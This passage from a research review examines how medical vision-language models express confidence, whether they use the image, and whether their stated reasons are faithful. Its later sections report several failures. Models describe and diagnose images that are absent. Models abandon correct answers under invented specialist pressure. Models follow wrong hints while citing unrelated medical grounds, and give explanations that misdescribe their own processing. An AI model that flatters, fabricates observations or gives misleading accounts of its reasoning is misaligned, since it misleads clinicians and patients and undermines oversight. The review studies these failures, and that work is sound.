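Simpler methods often did as well as DualRead on new data. SAPLMA, an older technique that also trains a classifier on internal states, averaged 0.70 and 0.69 for the two models on the six new collections, slightly higher than DualRead in both cases. On VQA-RAD, asking Qwen3-VL-2B each question eight times and counting how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for DualRead. DualRead needs far less computation than repeated questioning, but it requires access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

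Xie and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on the image. They replaced each image with a real one for which the same question has a different answer, and looked at cases where the model's answer went from right to wrong. On SLAKE, DualRead's confidence was higher for the original image in about 78% of these cases for Qwen3-VL-2B and 82% for MedGemma, counting ties as half. For the models' stated confidence, the figures were 52% and 50%, about chance. On the new collections, DualRead's figures were only 62% and 63%.

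These results bear on why stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale, a question the examination studies left open. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated scores were widely spread, and their average AUROC on the six new collections was 0.70. Afterwards, most scores were near the maximum and AUROC was 0.51, although accuracy had improved from 45% to 49%. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can therefore make its stated confidence uninformative, at least in a small model. The original model's AUROC of 0.70 was also higher than the 0.67 that DualRead later reached, though the two figures come from different sets of answers.

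### Hedges as ranges of probability

Radiologists usually express uncertainty in words rather than percentages. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 hedging phrases that a language model extracted more than ten times each from a set of annotated reports. The list excludes "difficult to assess" because that phrase describes the limits of the image rather than doubt about the finding.

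The simplest way to score such phrases is to give each one a fixed number. In one prompt, Byun and colleagues had models choose from twelve phrases and counted "almost certain" as 95%, "likely" as 70% and "unlikely" as 30%. On closed questions, InternVL3-8B was much worse calibrated with phrases (ECE 0.53) than with percentages (ECE 0.17). One possible reason is that "no, unlikely" is ambiguous. "Unlikely" may have referred to the disease, but the scoring treated it as doubt about the answer "no".

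Assigning each phrase a single probability also hides disagreement between readers. "Cannot exclude pneumonia" literally means only that the probability is above zero, and one doctor may take it to mean 5% and another 30%. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. They fitted these distributions to a survey of how radiologists understood common phrases.

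Suppose the radiologists in such a survey put "likely" at 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. The usual curve for this purpose is the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They follow from the mean $m$ and the variance $v$:

$$\alpha + \beta = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1 = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.138^2} - 1 \approx 10, \qquad \alpha = 0.7 \times 10 = 7, \qquad \beta = 3.$$

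"Likely" ranges from 51% to 87%, the middle 80% of this curve. About 23% of the curve lies below 60%. If treatment is worthwhile only above that probability, and the spread comes from differences between readers, nearly one doctor in four would withhold treatment after reading the same report that led the others to treat.

Wang and colleagues used these curves to check radiologists' calibration. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and treated the more detailed CT report as the truth. Findings that the radiologists called "possible" on the X-ray were present more often than the phrase implied, and "likely" ones less often. The radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and tended to be overconfident about infection. Individuals also differed in their preferred phrases and how well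 calibrated they were.

Wang and colleagues propose a list of substitutions to correct radiologists' wording. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, they suggest that a radiologist sometimes write "may" instead of "present" or "likely". The substitutions improved calibration when applied to existing reports, but the study did not test whether radiologists would follow the advice. A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the findings and phrases, and it was less accurate on the CT reports, which the study used as the ground truth.

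The same team asked language models to express confidence in their answers to general science questions. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.18 when it gave a probability and 0.07 when it picked a phrase from a list it had helped to define. This is a reason to test phrases on radiology images, but it doesn't show that they work there, because the models date from 2024 and the questions were not medical.

### Whether generated reports hedge in the right places

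A model that drafts radiology reports should hedge when the image is ambiguous and otherwise be definite. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this using radiologists' hedges. They linked phrases such as "may" and "cannot exclude" to the regions of the chest X-ray they describe, then trained a small model to look again at a region whenever it expressed doubt about that region in its reasoning. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its comment on a region matched what was there.

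The researchers counted 35% of 3,858 test cases as needing a second look. The model flagged 51.6% of all cases, including 64.3% of those that needed a second look. These figures imply that about 44% of its flags were justified and that it flagged about 45% of the cases that needed no second look. Before the reinforcement learning, it had flagged 25.5% of all cases and 25.6% of those that needed a second look, about what random flagging would achieve. The final model does better than chance, but a radiologist who checked only the flagged cases would review about half of all cases and miss more than a third of those that needed a second look.

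One example that the paper presents as a success contains a hedge that is only stylistic. The model's reasoning describes mild cardiomegaly, "which may indicate an enlarged heart". Cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, so there is nothing to doubt, and the radiologist reported the finding without a hedge. The training method makes such sentences more likely because a program inserted hedges into the example reasoning wherever a sentence matched one of the linked phrases.

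Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hedging phrases are a coarse signal of doubt and suggest radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities as alternatives. A model that perfectly matches radiologists' hedging will also copy their errors, so it will be overconfident if they write "likely" too readily. Some hedges may also depend on earlier scans or the patient's history, which a model given a single image doesn't see.

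Even a well-placed hedge can disappear when a language model later summarises or revises the report, as the tests on clinical documents showed.

### What a hospital would need for recalibration

Byun and colleagues recommend post-hoc calibration as the minimum for any medical vision-language model because it requires few resources. With their correction, which uses altered images, 10 to 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and the results levelled off at 100 to 200. A correction fitted on one of their three collections also worked reasonably well on the others.

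A hospital should be more careful than those numbers suggest. If a model is right about 60% of the time, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way with 25 cases, and 10 points with 100. A curve that is good enough on average across many experiments may still be wrong for a particular hospital that fits one. The hospital would also need to check different scanners, types of question and groups of patients separately, and refit the curve whenever the supplier changed the model.

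These studies did not test the most capable products. The largest model in the three studies of image questions has 38 billion parameters, and none of the three measured the confidence of a commercial system. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but Byun and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration don't necessarily improve together, so we can't assume that a stronger model's confidence needs no correction.

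Whole reports are also harder to label than short answers. A specialist can quickly tell whether an image is a CT or an MRI scan, but confirming "likely pneumonia" requires a later test or another scan. Wang and colleagues had such evidence only for patients who had both an X-ray and a CT. Doctors often order the CT because they are unsure after the X-ray, so a model recalibrated on those patients might be wrong about the many others whose X-ray seemed clear.

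## Experiments that remove the medical image

A model can be accurate and well calibrated without using the image. For example, if a question describes a feverish patient with a productive cough and asks what the attached chest X-ray shows, a model that answers "pneumonia" from the words alone will often be right, and its confidence may match its accuracy.

To test grounding, researchers keep the question and change the image. There are three common versions:

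- **No image.** The question refers to an image, but the researcher attaches none. A grounded model should point this out.
- **A blank image.** A white rectangle of the same size replaces the picture. The layout and length of the input stay the same, and only the medical content disappears.
- **A different image.** The new picture shows another disease, so a grounded model should change its answer.

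The researcher then checks whether the answer, the description of the image and the expressed confidence change too. By contrast, the disease stayed visible in the slightly altered images that Byun and colleagues used for recalibration. Most of these image-removal experiments measure answers and descriptions but not stated confidence. The best evidence on confidence is still the image swap by Xie and colleagues, in which stated confidence distinguished the right image from the wrong one no better than chance.

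### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. One question was about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". The questions covered 20 categories, only some of them medical. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. A reply that did neither was counted as a "mirage".

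The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The paper does not report checking GPT-5's verdicts against human ones, so the exact rates are less certain than the examples.

The models described the missing images in detail. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered a question about a retinal photograph by describing tiny bulges in the blood vessels, haemorrhages and yellowish deposits near the centre of the retina, all typical of diabetic retinopathy. Gemini-3-Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a non-existent brain scan. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same question about a tissue slide, one described kidney and the other heart muscle.

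These tests used the companies' developer programming interfaces. In the companies' own chat products, the models noticed the missing image more often, but this stopped when the researchers added a line saying that there was one attachment. A patient who forgets to attach a photograph may therefore get a warning, while the models may give no warning if hospital software announces an attachment and then fails to send it.

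### Which diagnoses the models invented

The same researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image without supplying any: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They ran each request 200 times. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common in total, including melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

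Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a false statement that there was one attachment and a request for a "final diagnosis". People who send in a picture of a mole also have more reason to worry than the average person with a mole. Any diagnosis is a mistake when there is no image, but we can't say how large the bias is without knowing how often such pictures show melanoma.

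Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tried a similar prompt on three newer models and added descriptions of the patient, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man". The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that the models refused to diagnose in about 82% of some 11,700 replies and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

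Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused to give a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient and image, and named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of its replies to 32-year-old Black patients asking about a chest X-ray. Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies to the 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused all 100 times.

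Gemini's refusals may be progress since Gemini-3-Pro, but the form also let the model leave the diagnosis empty, which the earlier prompt did not. Vohra also points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. The experiment can't show whether the models were repeating a stereotype or using accurate statistics, but in either case the diagnoses didn't come from an image.

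In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A program that extracts only the diagnosis would discard this warning, which a doctor reading the whole reply would see. The form also included a field for a confidence score, but the paper reports no results for it.

### Benchmark scores without images

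If models can answer an image test without the images, their scores are weak evidence of how well they interpret images. Asadi and colleagues calculated a "mirage score" by dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Four models had average mirage scores of 70–80% across six tests, three of them medical or biological.

The mirage score exaggerates the problem because it doesn't allow for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right half the time, so a model that scores 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% even if it guessed at random without them. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate $g$ from both accuracies:

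$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{without}} - g}{A_{\text{with}} - g}.$$

The table applies this to the published results for two tests, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). Both have five options per question, so $g$ is 20%.

| Test and model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
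| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept more than half of their above-chance performance without any image, which is a serious flaw in the tests. Gemini-3-Pro kept much less. On MicroVQA, it scored 32 points without images and gained another 37 when they were added, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them.

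To get a cleaner test, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was only 15.4%. The filtering affects this score, so it doesn't show that the model can barely read microscope images. Three models guessing at random would together eliminate about half of all five-option questions, and the filter keeps the questions on which the models tend to choose wrong options. That probably explains how the score could fall below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned tests only to compare the models included in the filtering.

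They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The test is flawed, since many of its answers can be inferred from the wording alone. But the small model had trained on questions from the same collection, so its success doesn't show that the larger models ignored the X-rays.

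GPT-5.1 also did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The researchers suggest that it uses hidden patterns in the questions more freely when it proceeds as if there were an image. They call this interpretation inferential, and they did not examine the model's internal processing. They also say they are not claiming that models never use images. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* quotes Asadi as saying that the models are "very good at interpreting images". The article also notes that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

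### Questions that need the image

Many questions about medical images can be answered from their text alone. One Italian examination question describes a brown, rough skin growth with clear margins on a 73-year-old man who has several similar ones. GPT-4o correctly identified a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis without the photograph, as many doctors might. A model can reasonably answer from the text, but it fails if it claims to see features in a missing photograph.

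*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, therefore separated out the questions that need the image. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA. The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone. The text often asked only "What is the diagnosis?"

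| Model | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Without the image, most of the models scored above the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because the answer options contained clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped to exactly 20%. The models may have memorised published questions and recognised them from their sets of options, or they may have picked the option that best fitted the others.

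GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, although the prompt told it to reply only with an option. On the JAMA questions, where the text was usually sufficient, it scored 68.9% without images, almost the same as with them. Refusing when the image is needed and answering when the text is sufficient is close to ideal behaviour, but an accuracy table makes GPT-4o look like the worst model. Studies that report accuracy without the image therefore need to report the number of refusals too.

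The image swap suggests that the models use the image more than Gu and colleagues conclude. For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. If GPT-5 had ignored the image, it would have kept its original answers and scored at most about 17% after the swap. It was right about half the time with the text unchanged, so the image must have influenced many of its answers. Gu and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the models rely on shortcuts, but acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

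### Asking "are you sure?"

Users can't easily run these experiments during a consultation, but anyone can challenge an answer. If models defended answers based on a real image more firmly than answers based on the text alone, a challenge would reveal when an answer wasn't based on the image.

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing the image on 60 image questions from the Italian state examination for doctors. The questions came from an earlier study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025). In that study, replacing the images with blanks lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points for three models and by 27.9 points for GPT-4o, largely because it refused to answer.

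The new study gave its main model, which the paper doesn't name, each question with both the real image and a white placeholder. The instructions allowed the model to abstain if the image was missing or unreadable. With the placeholder, it flagged the problem on 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of those. On the other 25, it gave no initial warning that the image was blank.

The paper calls the 29 answers confident, but it did not measure stated confidence. In one published transcript, the model wrote that the ECG image was empty and that in a real examination it would ask for the image to be displayed correctly, then chose option C. Someone who looked only at the answer letter would have missed that warning.

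The researchers then asked the model whether it was sure and told it to reconsider carefully, without giving a reason. Of the 56 questions it had answered in both conditions, it changed its answer on 35 (62.5%) with the real image and 29 (51.8%) with the blank one. It changed its answer only with the real image on eight questions and only with the blank one on two, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). If changed answers were a sign of a missing image, they would be more common with the blank one.

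Suppose half of a model's answers come from real images and half from blank ones. At these rates, blank images would account for 45% of the answers that change after the question and 56% of those that stay the same. A user who assumed that unchanged answers came from real images would be wrong slightly more often than one who guessed at random.

A stronger challenge didn't reveal the missing image either. When the researchers claimed that three specialists all agreed on another option, the model gave in on 94.4% of questions with the real image and 98.1% with the blank. Its first change of answer was always to the option the invented specialists preferred. A second model, tested on 38 of the questions, gave in on only 34.2% with the real image and 36.8% with the blank. Susceptibility to pressure thus varies greatly between models, but neither model's rate changed much when the image was removed.

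### How the question can do harm

Asking "are you sure?" can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 five-option questions right, then changes 60% of its answers at random when challenged. It loses 48 right answers. Of the 12 wrong answers it changes, only about three become right, because only one of the four other options is right for each question. Accuracy falls from 80% to about 35%. Even if the model changed all 20 wrong answers at random, it would gain only about five right ones.

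Felizzi and colleagues repeated the two challenges up to ten times on the 38 questions that the model had originally answered correctly both with and without the image. By the end, 100 answers had changed across all conditions, 99 of them from right to wrong. As the researchers point out, this proportion is so high because nearly all the answers were right to begin with, so it doesn't measure how often a challenge corrects a mistake. But 100 changes in 152 conversations is a high rate when almost none of the answers needed correcting.

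The model changed its answer ten times over ten challenges, and its descriptions of the image changed too. After one "are you sure?", it wrote that it saw an ECG in the blank image described above. Two challenges later, it wrote that the image did appear empty and that it had tried to see something that perhaps wasn't there, then picked another option.

Frequent answer changes were some indication of a question's difficulty. Over ten rounds of "are you sure?" with the real image, the model changed its answer an average of 6.8 times on the 38 questions and 9.6 times on seven that it had got wrong in both conditions. Sample consistency is a safer way to check for this instability because it doesn't challenge the model's answers. When the researchers repeated the questions without a challenge, the model gave the same answer on 57 of 60 with real images and 55 of 60 with blanks, so most of the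 changes came from the challenge. Neither method shows whether the model used the image.

### Too few answers that depend on the image

The model could answer 38 of the 60 questions correctly from the text alone, so it may have relied on the text even when it had the image. If so, those answers had the same basis in both conditions, and we would expect the model to defend them equally firmly. The experiment shows that how firmly the model defends an answer doesn't indicate whether it had an image. It provides much weaker evidence about whether a model defends an answer more firmly when that answer depends on the image.

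Only four questions clearly needed the image, since the model answered them correctly with it and not without it. The model abandoned all four correct answers at the first challenge of either kind. In one case, it correctly read the ECG as showing a heart attack at the front of the heart and explained why the attack was not at the back. After the claim about three specialists, it reinterpreted the same ECG to fit a heart attack at the back. This failure is worrying, but with only four questions, the true rate of abandoning such answers could be as low as 40%.

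The researchers list further limits. They used one examination in one language, and the model often identified the challenge as repetitive, which may have affected its later replies. The main model dates from 2025 or earlier because the researchers grouped the questions by its results in the earlier study. Newer models may respond differently, as the contrast between the two models suggests.

Felizzi and colleagues propose a sharper test for future work, in which the user makes a false claim about the image instead of questioning the answer in general. For example, the user might claim that an ECG shows a raised ST segment when it doesn't. A model that relies on the ECG should reject the claim when it has the image, and respond that it can't check the claim when the image is missing. Clinicians would have to write and verify a separate false claim for each image.

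## Experiments on the reasons a model gives

A doctor who is unsure about a model's answer can check the reason the model gave for it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its stated reason is true for 76 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. If the doctor finds that the reason is true, the chance that the answer is correct rises from 80% to 94% (76 out of 81).

Now suppose the model chooses an answer first and then looks for a true fact in the record to support it. It finds one for 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. After the doctor confirms the fact, the chance that the answer is right is 76 out of 95, or 80%, the same as before the check, although the doctor may well feel more certain.

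To tell these two kinds of model apart, researchers change something in the question and see what happens to the answer.

### How to test a stated reason

Say a model diagnoses pulmonary embolism and cites the patient's recent surgery and swollen calf. The simplest test removes what the model cited:

1. Ask the question and have the model list its reasons, with the passage in the question that supports each one.
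2. Delete one passage, such as the mention of the swollen calf, and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask again in a fresh conversation. If the answer changes, count that reason as one that mattered.
4. Restore the passage and repeat with the next reason.

In a hint test, the researcher records the model's answer to a plain question, then asks the question again with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the new explanation mentions it.

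A swap replaces one fact with another, as in a hiring example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, the model picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

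Swaps are harder to interpret in medicine. Matton and colleagues ask what it would mean to change a heart's ejection fraction (the share of its blood pumped out with each beat) from 30% to 35%. A model may be right to ignore so small a change, so in their medical experiment they removed facts instead of swapping them.

### Commercial models with facts removed and hints added

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 MedQA questions. The models answered each question and gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

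Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The missing words may not have caused some of those changes. Models at their default settings can give different answers to the same question, as the blank-image experiment showed.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing reasons "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", which they take as a sign that the reasons were unfaithful. Their measure doesn't support this wording, because it compares the share of wrong answers that removals corrected with the share of right answers that removals spoiled. For ChatGPT the first share was 28 percentage points higher (95% interval 2 to 54), but ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Its accuracy fell by two points across the removals, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected. The other two models also lost accuracy, and their intervals on this measure include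 zero.

The hints had a much larger effect. With a correct hint, all three models scored 99% or 100%. With a wrong one, they did badly:

| Model | Followed the wrong hint (95% interval) | Loss of accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% (65–82) | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% (71–87) | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% (77–91) | 74 points | almost never |

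Following the hint can be reasonable, because the hint presents the answer as a known fact and the model has no way to check whether the user has the answer key. The failure is in the explanations, most of which gave medical grounds for an option the model had chosen because of the hint. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint's influence more often, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other models.

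A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have the same effect in a clinic. If the model adopts the letter's diagnosis but cites only the patient's symptoms as its reasons, a doctor who has read the letter will mistake the answer for an independent second opinion and count the same evidence twice.

The rates of mention are probably somewhat too low, because a program searched the explanations for set phrases and could miss a subtle reference. Claude's replies were also limited to 300 tokens. The study tested only explicit hints, so it doesn't show how models treat vaguer or contradictory ones.

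A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed each model three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but it rarely affected the answers. An earlier study by Turpin and colleagues found that a similar pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, so newer models may be less vulnerable to it. MedQA questions may also be too easy for such a cue to matter.

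### Comparing cited facts with influential ones

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. If a model picks option A in 80% of runs, and in 60% after a removal, the fact mattered even though A is still the usual answer. Matton and colleagues measured such shifts by asking each version of a question 50 times:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs, and writes a version without each one.
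2. The model under test answers the original and every edited version 50 times, with explanations.
3. For each fact, the researchers compute how far its removal moved the distribution of answers. If $P(y)$ is the share of answers $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ the share after the removal, the effect is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_y P'(y)\,\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}.$$

4. GPT-4o reads the explanations, and the share that present the fact as a reason for the answer is its implied effect, EE.
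5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the facts in a question.

If removing a fact changes the split between two answers from 80–20 to 40–60, CE is 0.38. If the split changes only to 75–25, CE is 0.01. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite facts in line with their influence, and a negative score means that they tend to cite the less influential facts more often. Because each question has only a few facts, a statistical model pools information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

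On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The scores suggest that the explanations carried some information about what influenced the answers, but not much. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals, and it asks for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for three of its facts:

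| Fact | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE | Claude: CE | Claude: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Claude's explanations never cited the patient's mental state, the most influential fact in the question. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect. A doctor who checked those two facts would have confirmed both but learned little about what decided the answer.

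However, GPT-4o may have removed too much in its edit. The sentence that describes the patient as alert and oriented also says that she is anorexic. If GPT-4o removed both facts, the large effect would be due to the anorexia. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made errors and that their method can fail when facts are correlated.

GPT-4o's figures show another weakness of the score. None of the three facts had much effect on its answers, so the correlation depends on differences between very small numbers. A low score in such a case is weak evidence that the explanation is misleading.

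### Right answers with reasons that seem idle

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a removal test on six models using 150 MedQA questions. The models included GPT-4o-mini, the medical model MedGemma-27B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered the questions and named clinical concepts as the deciding factors. The researchers then deleted mentions of one concept at a time.

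Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, which they call the correctness paradox. Models that were more consistent across ten runs also tended to have lower shares (a correlation of −0.47). They conclude that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of faithful reasoning, and that a model which always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut.

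The study is small, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. The headline figure is 23.3%, but the results for the six models average 25%, as do the results for correct and incorrect answers combined. One table marks MedGemma's difference between correct and incorrect answers as statistically significant, but the note beneath it contradicts this. DeepSeek's score for the stability of its explanations is 0.66 in one place and 0.59 in another.

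The worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts that changed the answer. Neither is among the facts of the case as printed. Both are conclusions the model drew, so it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of cited concepts, which they interpret as agreement without shared reasoning. But two runs of the same model shared only about 7% on average, even though the full explanations were much alike. A simpler explanation for the low overlap is that the score probably counts "chest pain" and "substernal pain" as different concepts. If it does, a low score is weak evidence that two models reasoned differently.

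### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, ST elevation on the ECG and raised troponin, and treats any one of them as sufficient. Removing any single finding would not change the diagnosis, because the other two still produce it. A removal test would therefore score this explanation zero out of three, although the model used all three findings and named them correctly.

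The score would also be zero if the model had ignored all three facts and recognised a familiar examination question. Removing facts one at a time can't distinguish this from a case where the model relied on them. Removing all three at once can, at least in part, because a model that had relied on them should then change its answer or lose confidence. Testing every combination of five facts takes 32 versions of a question instead of six, which is practical for a short multiple-choice test. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their single removals give only a lower bound on the influence of the reasons, and they recommend removing several together.

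Redundancy could also explain much of the correctness paradox. When several findings point to the same disease, the question is easy, most models get it right, and removing any one finding rarely changes the answer. In Bolla and colleagues' results, the model MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer after 3.5% of removals on easy questions and 38% on hard ones.

Random variation works in the same direction. If a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%, two runs of the same question will differ 42% of the time. If the split is 95–5, they will differ about 10% of the time. A researcher who deletes an irrelevant word between the two runs would therefore mistake it for an influential one about four times as often with the 70–30 split.

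We can estimate how much of the result this might explain. Let $c$ be the share of runs that give the most common answer. Whatever the other answers are, the chance that two identical runs give different answers is between $1-c$ and $2(1-c)$. The next table compares this range with the published results.

| Model | Two identical runs would differ | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
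| MedGemma-27B | 4–8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8–16% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 8–16% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9–18% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17–34% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27–54% | 28% |

For the last three models, the removals changed no more answers than repeating the questions unchanged could have. For the first three, they changed more, so at least some of the cited concepts mattered. This calculation assumes that the removal test used the same random sampling as the ten repeated runs, which the paper doesn't specify. Even without random sampling, any edit would be more likely to change an answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternative.

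The reported link between consistency and low faithfulness may therefore come from the test itself. Wrong answers also tend to be less stable than right ones, which would widen the gap between them. Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty with a control: delete passages that the model did not cite, count how often the answer changes, and subtract that rate. Until they do, the result is a weak reason to distrust consistent answers.

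The evidence is also narrow. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports that tests of clinical reasoning cover faithfulness less well than any other dimension, and identifies only one clinical study that removes stated reasons. At least three such studies exist, but all use multiple-choice questions from MedQA. Real records are longer and repeat the same fact in several notes, which makes redundancy an even bigger problem.

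### The dispute over chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this text can't serve as an explanation of the model's processing without further tests. They consider a chain faithful if its steps affect the answer, the answer comes from those steps and not from some hidden factor, and the text includes every decisive factor. They also include soundness, meaning valid reasoning, as a criterion, but apply it less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly. They don't require the text to record every internal computation.

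In a study of general questions by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary addition with a rough look-up of sums of similar size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying digits, the method children learn at school.

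Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chain-of-thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain-of-thought accurately describing the model's processing. GPT-4o first sorted the papers, and the researchers then verified which ones were medical.

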